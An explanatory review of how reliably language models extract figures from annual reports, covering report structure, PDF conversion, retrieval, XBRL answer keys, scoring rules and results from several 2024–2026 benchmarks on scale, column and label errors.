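# How reliably language models extract figures from annual reports, and what makes them fail

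## What extracting a figure from an annual report involves

An annual report is a company's yearly account of its business and finances. Investors, lenders, suppliers and competitors look up figures in it, and some of them now ask a general-purpose language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do this for them. The request is usually short, such as "What was this company's revenue last year?", and the answer is a single number. Software first has to turn the report into text. Then the model, with or without help, has to find the right place in the text, pick the right number and attach the right unit.

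### The parts of an annual report

Annual reports are long. *LEDGER* (Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues, 2026) collects 4,999 of them from 738 companies. The median report has 124 pages, and the average length is about 126,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) describes a collection in which some reports are more than 700 pages long.

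Companies listed in the United States file a version of the annual report called Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The SEC sets the order of its topics. According to the SEC's investor guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, shareholders may receive a different document for the same year, sometimes a glossy one with less detail, though some companies send them the 10-K.

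The financial statements themselves fill only a few tables. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) compares the income statement, which normally covers a year, to a set of stairs, with sales at the top and a deduction at each step down to the net profit or loss. The balance sheet lists what the company owns (assets), what it owes (liabilities) and what is left for shareholders (equity) on a single date. Assets equal liabilities plus equity. The cash flow statement records cash received and paid over the year, grouped into operating, investing and financing activities. Another table shows changes in equity.

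The notes come next, often filling many pages, and they explain the accounting choices and break down the totals. They usually include segment tables, which split the company's sales and profits by line of business, region or type of customer, and sometimes by all three. The management commentary is separate from the accounts, and in it the company's leaders describe the year in their own words. In a 10-K, this commentary is Item 7, just before the financial statements in Item 8.

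The same quantity appears in several places in an annual report. Revenue may appear on a highlights page, in the income statement, in a segment table and in the commentary. Net income comes at the end of the income statement and usually appears again near the top of the cash flow statement, which starts from profit and adjusts it to reach cash. Some of this overlap is deliberate. IFRS 18, a new international standard on the layout of accounts, replaces IAS 1 for reporting years that begin on or after 1 January 2027 (XBRL International, *EU officially adopts IFRS 18*, 2026). Under IFRS 18, the main statements are structured summaries and the notes hold the detail behind them (European Commission, *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, 2025). A company may leave a line out of a statement and give the amount only in the notes if the summary is useful without it.

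Copies of a figure within a report may differ, because commentary often rounds and may use non-GAAP measures, which are figures such as "adjusted" profit that depart from the accounting rules. A company that prints one in its 10-K must also show how it differs from the closest official figure. The same value can also belong to unrelated quantities. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports that the 780-page annual statement of accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat contains 58,791 numbers, of which only 15,960 are distinct. Searching such a document for a value will often produce several hits.

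### Four things that identify a figure

Digits alone do not identify a fact. As *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a set of test questions on financial documents, notes, the same number means different things for a quarter and a fiscal year, or for a whole group and one segment. Four things pin a figure down:

- the line item, meaning the named quantity, such as revenue or total assets;
- the scope, meaning the part of the business it covers: the whole group, the parent company or one segment;
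- the period, or for a balance sheet the date;
- the unit together with its scale, such as millions of dollars.

IFRS 18 has much the same list. The European Commission's text requires a company to display prominently its name, whether the accounts cover a single entity or a group, the date or period, the currency and the level of rounding. But these facts appear apart from the number itself. The line item is at the left end of the row, the period is at the head of the column, the scope is in the title, and the scale is in a note above the table, called the scale statement.

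Here is an invented example.

Norbeck Tools: consolidated income statement, year ended 31 December (in millions of dollars, except per share)

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 4,812 | 4,395 |
| of which Industrial segment | 2,960 | 2,704 |
| Other income | 59 | 45 |
| Total revenue and other income | 4,871 | 4,440 |
| Costs and taxes | 4,469 | 4,088 |
| Net income | 402 | 352 |
| Earnings per share | 2.01 | 1.76 |

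"Consolidated" means the table covers the whole group. If someone asks for Norbeck's group revenue in 2025, the right answer is $4,812 million, or $4,812,000,000. At least four wrong answers use numbers printed in the same table.

A model that leaves out the scale answers $4,812, which has the right digits but is a million times too small. There is no default scale to assume, because IFRS 18 lets companies report in thousands or millions as long as they disclose which, and Indian companies often report in crore, a unit of ten million. One scale also doesn't always apply to a whole table. The words "except per share" exempt the last row, and a model that scaled every row would report earnings of $2.01 million per share.

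Reading one column too far to the right gives $4,395 million, the previous year's revenue. This is a comparative figure, meaning the same line item for an earlier period. IFRS 18 requires comparatives for nearly all amounts in the accounts, so almost every figure is next to one with the right label, scope and unit but the wrong year. Companies also sometimes revise the earlier year's figure when they change how they present an item. Norbeck's 2024 and 2025 reports could therefore give different but genuine figures for its 2024 revenue.

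The answer $2,960 million has the wrong scope because it is the revenue of the Industrial segment. This is clear from the table above, but in a real report the segment table may be in a subsection about one division, pages away from any group total. Every row may then have an ordinary label such as "revenue". Spörer warns that both human annotators and models easily mistake such figures for those of the whole company.

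The last slip, $4,871 million, comes from a row with a similar label. It is only 1.2% too high, so nobody would notice it just by checking whether the figure is plausible. Companies also use different labels for the same item. IFRS 18 lets a company write "net income" for "profit or loss" and "balance sheet" for "statement of financial position", and US companies also call the income statement a statement of earnings or of operations. Similar labels can also refer to different amounts. Gross revenue is sales before returns and discounts, while net revenue is sales after them. Moslonka and colleagues, who label 31 line items for each report, have to distinguish cash that includes restricted cash from cash that excludes it, and three versions of long-term debt that differ in what they include.

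### How a PDF becomes text

Companies commonly publish annual reports as PDF files, which have less structure than they appear to. According to *Converting a PDF file to text*, the manual for the open-source converter pdfminer.six, a PDF stores text only as characters and their positions, without paragraphs, words or even spaces.

The converter rebuilds words, lines and boxes of text by measuring distances. It first joins characters that are close together at the same height into a line, and inserts a space wherever the gap is wide enough. Next, it joins lines into a box if they overlap horizontally and are close vertically. Finally, it merges the boxes into a hierarchy for the page, starting with the nearest pair.

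This works well for ordinary paragraphs. In a table, the gap between a row label and its number can be too wide for the converter to treat them as one line. It then puts the labels in one box and each column of numbers in its own box. Norbeck's table might come out as "Revenue, of which Industrial segment, Other income" and so on, with "4,812, 2,960, 59" further down. A model can still pair the two lists by counting, but if an entry is missing from one list, every pair after it will be mismatched.

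Converters handle this differently. *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) describes six open-source tools, three with built-in table extraction and three that return tables as plain text. *Beyond Top-K* reports that, of the converters considered for the Gujarat accounts, one put thirty table rows into a single cell and another separated the row labels from their numbers.

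Another method starts from an image of the page. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which is now often a language model that accepts images, converts the image to text and marks up the tables as rows and columns. Moslonka and colleagues converted their whole collection this way. According to the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), the software must still align each value with its row header, which gives the accounting concept, and its column header, which gives the date. Layout makes this harder in financial reports than in most documents. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Markdown Conversion of Financial Tables* (2025) lists rotated tables, headers on several levels, columns that the layout only implies, and missing grid lines.

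Some conversion errors are easier to notice than others. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of converters by a company that sells one, classes swapped column headers as critical because they can mislead a reader. It classes a value missing under an intact caption as less severe because the gap is visible. If a converter swapped "2025" and "2024" above Norbeck's table, a model could read the resulting text perfectly and still give the wrong answer, $4,395 million. The scale statement can also be lost, since it appears only once, usually outside the grid. When a table continues onto a second page, that page may hold only rows of numbers.

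### Selected pieces or the whole report

Once the report is text, someone has to decide how much of it the model will see. A retrieval pipeline is software that passes on only the parts that look relevant. Spörer uses a plain one, which makes a convenient example:

1. Split. The software cuts the report into pieces, or chunks, of 1,000 tokens. Each chunk repeats the last 200 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence on the boundary survives whole in at least one of them. A report of 126,000 tokens yields about 158 chunks.
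2. Embed. A separate, smaller model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Texts on similar subjects get coordinates that lie close together.
3. Rank. The same small model embeds the question, and the software sorts the chunks by their closeness to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way.
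4. Pass on. The software pastes the top five chunks into the language model's prompt along with the question.

The model therefore receives at most 5,000 tokens, about 4% of an average report. If those tokens do not include the right page, the model cannot extract the right figure, however capable it is. It may still receive a misleading passage, such as a paragraph of commentary on one segment's revenue, which can resemble the question more closely than a dense table does.

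Splitting can also damage a table that survived conversion. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *FINTAGGING*, collected 12,801 tables from 10-K filings. With their markup included, the tables average about 1,200 tokens, more than one of Spörer's chunks can hold. A cut through the middle of a table leaves the column headings and scale statement in one chunk and the lower rows in the next, and a 200-token overlap will not always be enough to include them together.

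The alternative is to give the model the whole report, which must fit in its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Some windows now exceed a million tokens, so an average report fits easily. Even a 700-page report would come to about 640,000 tokens at the density of the reports in *LEDGER*, roughly 900 tokens a page. This method avoids the risk that a ranking step leaves out the page with the figure. But the model has to process about 25 times as much text as in the example above, and it has to pick out the right figure from all the comparatives, segment figures and similar labels in the document. Neither method corrects conversion errors.

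### XBRL tags as answer keys

Testing a model on thousands of figures requires an answer key, the set of values that the test treats as correct. Compiling one by hand is slow. Spörer's annotators worked on theirs full-time for several weeks. Many companies have already done similar work for their regulators.

XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a standard for machine-readable accounts. Its basic unit is the fact. XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials* gives the example of a $10 million profit at Acme Inc. in 2013, which consists of a value (10 million), a concept (profit), a unit (dollars), a period (2013) and an entity (Acme Inc.). Further labels, called dimensions, can narrow the fact to one region or segment. The concepts come from a published list, called a taxonomy. Wang and colleagues counted 17,688 concepts in the taxonomy for US accounting rules.

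US-listed companies attach these labels directly to the numbers in the filing. According to the SEC's *Inline XBRL*, the requirement covers the financial statements in a 10-K, including footnotes. A person sees an ordinary page and software reads the XBRL tags behind it. Scale has a field of its own, which XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026) explains as a power of ten:

value = displayed number × 10^scale

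Norbeck's tag on 4,812 would carry the concept for revenue, the period from 1 January to 31 December 2025, the unit US dollars and a scale of 6, which makes the value 4,812,000,000. The tag on 2,960 could carry the same concept and period plus a dimension for the Industrial segment. The tag on 4,395 would have a different period, and the tag on 4,871 a different concept. Each wrong answer above corresponds to a field in the tag, so tags make good answer keys. They record what a figure refers to as well as its value, and the company itself supplied them. They are also plentiful. Wang and colleagues drew 261,457 tagged numbers from 142 filings.

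Companies may add their own concepts when the tagging taxonomy has none that fits, which makes comparison between companies harder. Two tags for the same fact can hold different values because of rounding or mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe tagging as still largely manual and prone to error. Tests on reports without a US filing need another source of correct answers. Moslonka and colleagues use commercial data services and caution that their answer key may contain restated figures or vendor errors. A test can therefore mark a correct answer wrong.

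### Scoring an answer

With a key in hand, two measures are standard. Recall is the share of correct values that the model returned, and precision is the share of returned values that are correct:

recall = correct answers ÷ values in the key

precision = correct answers ÷ values returned

Suppose the answer key has ten values and a model returns eight, six of them correct. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. A blank lowers recall as much as a wrong answer does, but only the wrong answer lowers precision, so the difference between the two measures indicates how often a model abstains. In retrieval, recall instead means the share of relevant pages that the search found. If revenue appears on four pages and the search finds one of them, recall is 25%, even though that one page may be enough to answer the question.

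The definition of a correct answer also varies between studies. Exact matching accepts only the value in the answer key. Moslonka and colleagues accept values within 0.05% of it. For Norbeck's revenue that is about $2.4 million either way, so "$4.81 billion" passes and "$4.8 billion" fails. A tolerance of 2% would also accept $4,871 million, the figure with the wrong label. Spörer has another language model compare the answers, with instructions to ignore rounding and differences of unit. When a question asks for several key figures, the model is instructed to accept an answer that covers at least 60% of them, provided it includes the headline ones. Accuracy under that rule measures something different from the share of single values that match a tag.

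Errors come in two kinds. A misread figure is a real number from the source with the wrong label, year, scope or scale. A hallucination is a stated figure or fact that the source does not support. Spörer's instructions make the same distinction, classing a number that is in the text but assigned to the wrong label or year as an error and not a hallucination. By these definitions, all four wrong answers about Norbeck are misreadings, while $4,930 million would be a hallucination because it is not in the table and cannot be derived from it. Someone who searches the report for 4,930 will find nothing and become suspicious, whereas a search for 4,395 will find the revenue row.

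## Tests that give the model the right page

The simplest way to test how well a model reads accounts is to find the page that holds the figure, put its text into the prompt and ask for the figure. This removes the risk that a ranking step will miss the page, and the model does not have to find it among a hundred others. If the text is intact, a wrong answer can only be a reading error, in which the model took the wrong row, column or scale, or made up a number. Such tests also give a rough ceiling on the accuracy of longer processes, since a model that misreads a page it is given will probably also misread it after finding it itself.

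### ChatGPT-4 and Bard on Swiss reports

In *Assessing Large Language Models Used for Extracting Table Information*, Balsiger, Dimmler and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on the 2022 reports of large Swiss companies. They collected 46 reports and dropped three because the PDFs blocked copying. They pasted the balance sheet, the income statement and the neighbouring pages from each of the other 43 into ChatGPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Six questions asked for amounts, such as inventories or total equity, and two asked for the currency. ChatGPT-4 gave the right amount 77.5% of the time and Bard 50.8%.

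In 57 answers the digits were right but the magnitude was wrong, and 55 of those amounts were a thousand times too small. A chatbot that made this mistake usually made it for the whole table. It happened with 13 companies, 11 of which reported in thousands.

The chatbots also struggled when the requested amount did not exist. In 40% of the income-statement questions, the report did not contain the requested line. Gross profit, for instance, does not apply to a bank. ChatGPT-4 recognised this in about half of these cases and Bard in fewer than one in ten. Both chatbots are now obsolete, but their successors still make scale errors and sometimes answer when the figure is missing.

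### How Filing-Evidence works

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) built a much larger test, Filing-Evidence, which has 1,000 questions on 90 filings from 45 large US companies. The filings are each company's latest annual report (10-K) and quarterly report (10-Q) as of 15 November 2026. Half are therefore quarterly, though their financial statements look much the same as those in annual reports.

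Each question names a line item, a company and a period. The model receives three pages in random order: the page with the answer, a page next to it and a random page as a distraction. For 125 of the questions, none of the three pages contains the figure, and the right response is "not found". The answer key comes from the companies' XBRL tags.

A bare number is not enough. The model has to return the number, its scale, the page it came from and a word-for-word quote from that page. A program then checks four things without looking at the answer key:

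1. The answer is in the required format.
2. The cited page is one of the three that the model received.
3. The quote appears word for word on that page.
4. The number appears in the quote.

An answer counts as correct only if it passes all four checks and matches the key. The scoring ignores plus and minus signs because filings display negative amounts inconsistently. The prompt calls for the complete line from the filing, but the checker accepts any unbroken passage, and in about one in six correct answers the quote was something other than one whole line.

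An AI assistant checked the questions by comparing four samples of 100 with the filings. In the first three rounds, 87, 76 and 96 questions passed, and Nandula revised the question-writing program after each round. In the fourth, 98 passed, which met the threshold Nandula had set. The faults were in the wording of the questions, and the assistant judged all 400 sampled answer-key values correct.

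Nandula did not independently verify the full sample. If about 2% of the questions are still faulty, they could account for a noticeable part of the best model's errors, since it gets only 17% wrong, but they would hardly matter for a model that gets 40% wrong.

### Accuracy by model and by type of content

Nandula tested ten open models from ten developers. They have between 7 and 21 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each can run on a single consumer graphics card, so an organisation could run one on its own hardware and keep its documents in-house. The ten models are far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so their scores are a poor guide to how well those chatbots would do.

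In the plain setup, where the model answers once and directly, accuracy on the 875 answerable questions ranged from 17.1% for OLMo-3-7B to 82.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B's lead over the runner-up, gpt-oss-20b (74.4%), is too large to be due to chance. Model size explains little of the ranking. Qwen3.5-9B has fewer than half as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, and Phi-4, the second largest model, came eighth. Newer models didn't always score higher either, since OLMo-3-7B is newer than six of the nine models that beat it.

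The type of content made a large difference. The middle column below pools all ten models, and the last column gives the best one.

| Where the figure is | Ten models | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main statements, current period | 79.2% | 94% |
| Quarter or year-to-date figures in a 10-Q | about 72% | 96% |
| Tables in the notes | about 67% | 88% |
| Main statements, prior period | about 67% | 93% |
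| Units and per-share items | 50.5% | 79% |
| Segments | 46.0% | 71% |
| Numbers in prose | 41.4% | 58% |

The two rows on the main statements cover current and prior figures, which come from the same kind of table, with the same labels and scale, and differ mainly in their column. The ten models still scored about 12 points lower when asked for the earlier year. For Qwen3.5-9B the difference was only one point, so a small model can choose the right column well.

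Questions about segments and prose were hard even for Qwen3.5-9B. Nandula does not test why. Segment tables may be hard because they repeat the same labels for each part of the business, and prose because it has no rows or columns. A sentence may give this year's amount, last year's amount and the change between them, and only the grammar shows which is which. The ranking also changes on prose, where gpt-oss-20b got 73% of the questions right, 15 points more than Qwen3.5-9B.

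An older study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Few-Shot KPI Extraction from Financial Reports* (Deußer, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), tested whether nine models could extract key figures, and what each one measured, from sentences in financial reports. The best model, Mistral Large, had a precision of 35% and a recall of 27%. These scores overstate how hard it is to read a figure, because the scoring also compared the model's label for each figure with the original label, word by word.

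### Wrong answers that pass every check

If an answer fails a check, software can discard it or send it to a person. Wrong values that pass all four checks are more dangerous. Nandula calls them "confident-wrong", although the models report no confidence; "hidden errors" is a plainer name. In the plain setup, the ten models produced 944 hidden errors, between 36 and 151 each.

They also gave 5,293 correct answers, so about 15% of the answers to answerable questions that passed every check were wrong. The share was about 5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 23% for Phi-4.

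The hidden errors were of three types:

- 57% had the wrong scale or unit, with the right digits;
- 30% gave another figure from the right line, belonging to a different period or column;
- 13% were figures for the wrong item.

One of the column errors came from Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model. The question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months ended 30 September 2025. The model quoted this line from page 48 of the 10-Q:

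Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145

Brackets mark negative amounts. A 10-Q table with four columns usually gives the latest three months and the same period a year earlier, then the latest nine months and the same period a year earlier. The right answer is therefore the last number, 3,145, which matches the answer key. The model answered −2,874, in millions, which in that layout is the nine-month figure for 2026. A user would read a decrease of $2.9 billion instead of an increase of $3.1 billion.

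The answer passed all four checks. It had the right format, page 48 was among the supplied pages, the quoted line appeared on that page word for word, and the line contained 2,874. The line also contained the other three numbers, so any of them would have passed with the same quote. The column headings that show which number is which are at the top of the table, outside the quoted line.

Scale errors go undetected for a similar reason. Suppose a model accurately quotes the revenue row of the invented Norbeck Tools table, "Revenue 4,812 4,395". The quote fits an answer of $4,812, $4,812 thousand or $4,812 million equally well. Only the scale statement above the table, which the quote leaves out, shows that the figure is in millions.

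A person who read the full quoted line could notice that the model had picked the wrong item. If a model reported Norbeck's total revenue and other income as its revenue, the line would begin "Total revenue and other income". The program would still accept the answer because it does not check labels. Nobody can spot a wrong column or scale from the row alone, and those two types make up 87% of the hidden errors.

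The quote check keeps out hallucinated numbers that appear nowhere on the supplied pages, because each number must appear in a genuine quote, but it does not catch misread figures. Nandula suggests that a stronger checker could also require the model to quote the column heading and the units statement, and then verify how they relate to the figure.

A checker can also use a separate source. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system for answering questions about companies, a check that used the same evidence as the model caught 35% of errors caused by corrupted evidence, while a check against an independent source caught 77%. This was a controlled experiment meant to find the upper limit, so the gain in ordinary use may be smaller.

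Nandula's breakdown of errors has two weaknesses. First, the grading program sorted the errors by fixed rules, and Nandula did not carry out a planned manual review of 20 errors per model. Second, for 30 of the answerable questions, the page with the answer did not state the scale, so a model could only infer it from elsewhere or guess. Excluding these questions changes no model's accuracy by more than 2.3 points and lowers the share of scale and unit errors from 57% to 54%, so most of the scale errors occurred on pages that stated the scale.

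Scale errors are also common outside this test. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) blanked out numbers in sentences from the management commentary in large US companies' 10-K filings, then asked models to restore them from the tables in the same section. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger open model than most of Nandula's, restored 37.0% correctly. Correcting only the scale of its answers would have raised that to 57.7%, so about a third of its errors were scale errors.

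### A second attempt and a reasoning mode

Nandula tried two ways of improving the answers without further training. One was to let the model retry once if its answer failed a check. The program identified the failed check without revealing the answer.

The other was reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. Five of the ten models have this mode, and they could generate up to 8,192 tokens per question in it, compared with 512 in the plain setup. One of the five, gpt-oss-20b, always reasons, so its comparison is between low and high effort.

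The table gives accuracy on the 875 answerable questions and, in brackets, the number of hidden errors.

| Model | Plain | One retry | Reasoning mode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% (36) | 84.5% (36) | 74.6% (16) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% (112) | 77.4% (118) | 80.7% (56) |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% (64) | 76.2% (72) | 81.3% (38) |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% (110) | 73.0% (111) | 82.3% (61) |
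| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7% (77) | 69.6% (86) | none |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4% (117) | 64.3% (134) | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% (102) | 62.7% (124) | none |
| Phi-4 | 57.3% (151) | 60.8% (167) | none |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% (105) | 42.4% (105) | 54.4% (72) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% (70) | 17.3% (70) | none |

The retry raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 points. It never reduced the hidden errors, because a hidden error has already passed every check and the program never sends it back. The retry can add new ones, though. A model told that its number was not in its quote may correct the number, or it may keep the wrong number and look for another line that contains it. If it quotes such a line, the answer passes the checks but is still wrong.

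Phi-4 retried 177 answers, of which 31 became correct and 16 became hidden errors. Over all ten models, the retry produced 204 more correct answers and 79 more hidden errors. Whether the retry is worthwhile depends on what happens to rejected answers. If a person would have looked up the rejected figures anyway, the retry saves some work but adds one wrong number to the accepted answers for every two or three right ones.

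Reasoning mode worked better on the hidden errors. Across the five models, they fell by 43%, from 427 to 243, and the drop was statistically significant for every model except Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Accuracy rose by 6 to 12 points for four of the five. GLM-4.6V-Flash went from 70.9% to 82.3%, close to Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy without reasoning.

Reasoning multiplied the average number of generated tokens by 8 to 67, depending on the model. The total number of tokens grew by a smaller factor because the three supplied pages stayed the same length. But generating text is slow, and someone extracting thousands of figures on one graphics card would notice the difference.

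Qwen3.5-9B was the exception. Its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6% because it often reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. This happened on 180 questions, and on 88 of those it produced no answer that the program could read. On the 699 answerable questions that it finished within the limit, its accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 84.4% for its plain answers to the same questions.

The questions the model failed to finish were not especially hard. Nandula's figures imply that it got about three quarters of them right when answering directly. A higher limit might recover most of the loss, though Nandula did not try one. Part of the fall in the model's hidden errors, from 36 to 16, may also come from unfinished answers, since a missing answer cannot be a hidden error.

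### When the figure is not on the supplied pages

The 125 questions without an answer on the supplied pages test whether a model can decline to answer. In the plain setup, the ten models correctly answered "not found" 93% of the time. Gemma-3-12B scored lowest, at 77.6%, and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 was right every time.

These scores need to be read alongside accuracy on the answerable questions, because a model that answered "not found" to everything would also get 100%. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 found only 42.3% of the figures that were there. OLMo-3-7B correctly declined 121 of the 125 unanswerable questions but got only 17.1% of the answerable ones right. Qwen3.5-9B is more useful because it correctly declined 124 of the 125 and got 82.7% of the answerable ones right.

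Nandula's results are much better than Bard's on the Swiss reports, but the wording of the task may explain some of the difference. Nandula's prompt includes "not found" as a possible answer, whereas Bard was asked only how much the company had earned or owned, which implies that the amount is there.

The ten models gave something other than "not found" 82 times when they should have declined, and 73 of those answers passed every check. Each of the 73 had a genuine quote containing a real number, but the quoted line did not answer the question. Nandula counts these separately from the 944 hidden errors. This matters for retrieval pipelines because the search will sometimes return the wrong pages, and a valid quote does not reveal that it has.

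### Results for larger models

No published test appears to give the strongest models of 2026 the right page of an annual report and score them on extracting individual figures. The closest tests of those models use other documents or harder questions.

*FinSheet-Bench* (2026) tests models on financial spreadsheets supplied with the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in reasoning mode, about 80%. On one large spreadsheet, covering 152 companies and eight funds, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% and the other two scored 55%. Strong models can therefore differ widely on a large table even when they have the right document. The questions range from simple lookups to complex reasoning, so the overall scores do not isolate reading errors.

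Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) includes a task that supplies only the pages needed for each question. However, its documents are credit agreements rather than annual reports, and some questions require judgement, such as whether a contract has unusual terms. Claude Opus 5 leads the leaderboard at 73.19%, but the leaderboard does not separate this task from two others that supply much longer stretches of the agreement.

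Databricks, a data company, also gave GPT-5.5 the right pages for questions from its own test, *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), and found it better than GPT-5.4. The questions require several steps of reasoning over US Treasury bulletins, some of them scans from the 1940s, so the results do not carry over to extracting a single figure from a modern annual report.

Tests of somewhat older models come closer to the task. Zhang and colleagues report separate results for 1,606 blanks that a model could fill by copying a single table cell. Claude Sonnet 4 filled 97.0% of these correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.8% and GPT-4.1 91.1%. The section contained 19 tables on average, so the models still had to find the right cell. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score understates how well it read the figures. Across all types of blank, it got the value right 97.8% of the time and lost most of its remaining marks on units such as the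 dollar sign.

These three models had an advantage because they also screened the questions. Zhang and colleagues kept a blank only if all three judged that the tables contained the answer, which may have removed the cases these models find hardest. The effect seems to be small, since the same models scored between 93.9% and 96.7% on 212 lookups that human experts had selected.

Three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, were run on both Zhang's and Nandula's tests, and all three did worse on Zhang's lookups. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, filled in 47.8% of Zhang's blanks correctly but answered 58.9% of Nandula's questions correctly. If Zhang's test is also harder for large models, they should read more than 90% of Nandula's figures correctly, though nobody has run them on Nandula's test.

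In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, 150 questions about company filings from a test called FinanceBench, along with the full pages that contained the evidence. It answered 94% correctly and got nine wrong. Many FinanceBench questions require reasoning as well as looking up figures, so in some of the nine the model may have read every figure correctly but made a mistake in calculation or interpretation.

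## Tests of matching labels to accounting concepts

A model can read every number on a page correctly and still give the wrong answer because it mistakes what a row measures. Companies choose their own labels, so one accounting concept has many names, and one name can refer to several concepts. Figures for the same concept also appear in different tables and columns and for different years, and a model may find one and miss the others. Most tests of these difficulties use short excerpts from reports, so that the model does not have to search for the right page.

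### One concept with many names

Yue, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging LLMs for KPIs Retrieval from Hybrid Long-Document*, gave an early account of how reports use different labels for the same accounting concept. They collected 288 annual and quarterly reports from 18 companies and extracted nine key figures, such as revenue and total equity. AMD's 2022 report gives revenue of $23,601 million under both "Net revenue" and "Total net revenue". Apple uses "total net sales", Coca-Cola "net operating revenues", and Nike sometimes "total Nike, Inc. revenues".

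Labels can also change between one company's reports. The SEC warns companies against calling the same item "Operating revenue" in the quarterly report and "Total operating revenue" in the annual one.

Yue and colleagues also asked models that are now obsolete for the same item under two names. With a plain method, the answer was within 1% of the right value 30.6% of the time for "revenue" and 23.6% for "total net sales". Their pipeline, which has the model summarise the most relevant parts of the report before extracting the number, raised these scores to 85.8% and 80.9%.

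They conclude that the pipeline handles ambiguous labels better, because the gap between the two names shrank relative to the scores. The equity results are less encouraging, because the gap grew from about 3 percentage points to 10. The score for "total equity" rose from 2.6% with the plain method to 46.9% with the pipeline, and the score for "total stockholders' equity" rose from 5.2% to 56.6%. The pipeline made the model much more accurate overall, but the wording of the request still mattered. The two equity labels also don't always mean the same thing, since total equity includes any stakes that outsiders hold in the group's subsidiaries.

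The pipeline matched labels more accurately when the request included more detail. Its accuracy was 34.0% when the request named only the item, and 63.9% when it also gave the company and the period.

### One name for different concepts

The opposite problem, where the same label covers different amounts, is harder to notice because the label looks right. Tesla's 2015 annual report gives automotive revenue of $3,741.0 million for that year. The 2016 report also has an "Automotive" line for 2015, with the same XBRL tag, but the amount is $3,431.6 million because Tesla had moved $309.4 million of leasing revenue to a separate line. Either figure is a defensible answer when a model is asked for Tesla's automotive revenue in 2015.

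Martin (2026), in *Reclassified to Conform*, uses this case and a similar one from Apple. In the financing section of Apple's cash flow statement, "Other" for 2020 was −$126 million in one annual report and $754 million in the next. Apple had stopped showing $880 million of proceeds from issuing shares as a separate line and added them to "Other".

Such changes are common. Martin wrote a program that compares successive annual reports and infers which lines a company merged, split or moved. It has to infer these changes from the numbers because companies do not publish a machine-readable record of them. The program found at least one change in the history of 194 out of 200 randomly chosen companies, but in only 17% of the comparisons between one year's statement and the next. The problem will therefore probably affect someone who has a model assemble a ten-year series, but seldom someone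 who wants a single current figure.

### MultiFinGround's paired tasks

MultiFinGround is the largest test of both difficulties. Qian, Wang and colleagues (*Recognition Is Not Grounding*, 2026) built it from the 2025 annual reports of 90 companies, 30 each in English, French and Greek. European rules require the companies to tag their main statements with concepts from the international accounting standards, and these tags serve as the answer key. The models receive the text and tables without the tags.

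The main part of the test has 521 groups of excerpts covering 187 concepts. Each group contains one excerpt in each language, from three different companies, and every excerpt has at least one figure for the same concept. Most excerpts are small windows cut from a table: the header, the row with the figure, and a few rows on either side. The models work on each group twice, in separate calls:

- **Naming.** The figures for the concept are marked, and the model picks the concept they share from four options.
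- **Selecting.** The model receives the name of the concept and picks out every figure that belongs to it. A group has about 41 numbered figures, of which 7.8 on average are correct.

In the invented Norbeck Tools table, the naming task would mark four revenue figures: 4,812 and 4,395 for the group, and 2,960 and 2,704 for the Industrial segment alone. It would offer options such as revenue, profit, other income and cost of sales. The selecting task would ask for all revenue figures, and the full answer would be the same four numbers. If a model returned only 4,812, the figure would be correct, but readers could not calculate from it that revenue grew by 9.5%.

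### Correct names, incomplete sets

Qian and colleagues tested 15 models. Eight of them are general-purpose models from major developers, though none is among the strongest of late 2026. The table gives their results in percent. The column for missed figures covers only groups whose concept the model named correctly.

| Model | Named the concept | Missed at least one figure | No usable selection |
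|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 99.0 | 26.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.3 | 29.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 98.5 | 31.8 | 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.8 | 34.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.4 | 34.6 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.5 | 36.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.3 | 38.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.5 | 41.9 | 34 |

All eight models named the concept almost every time, but they missed at least one figure in 26.6% to 41.9% of the groups they had named correctly. Their errors in selecting figures were mostly omissions, since between 88.5% and 100% of the figures they selected in each language were correct.

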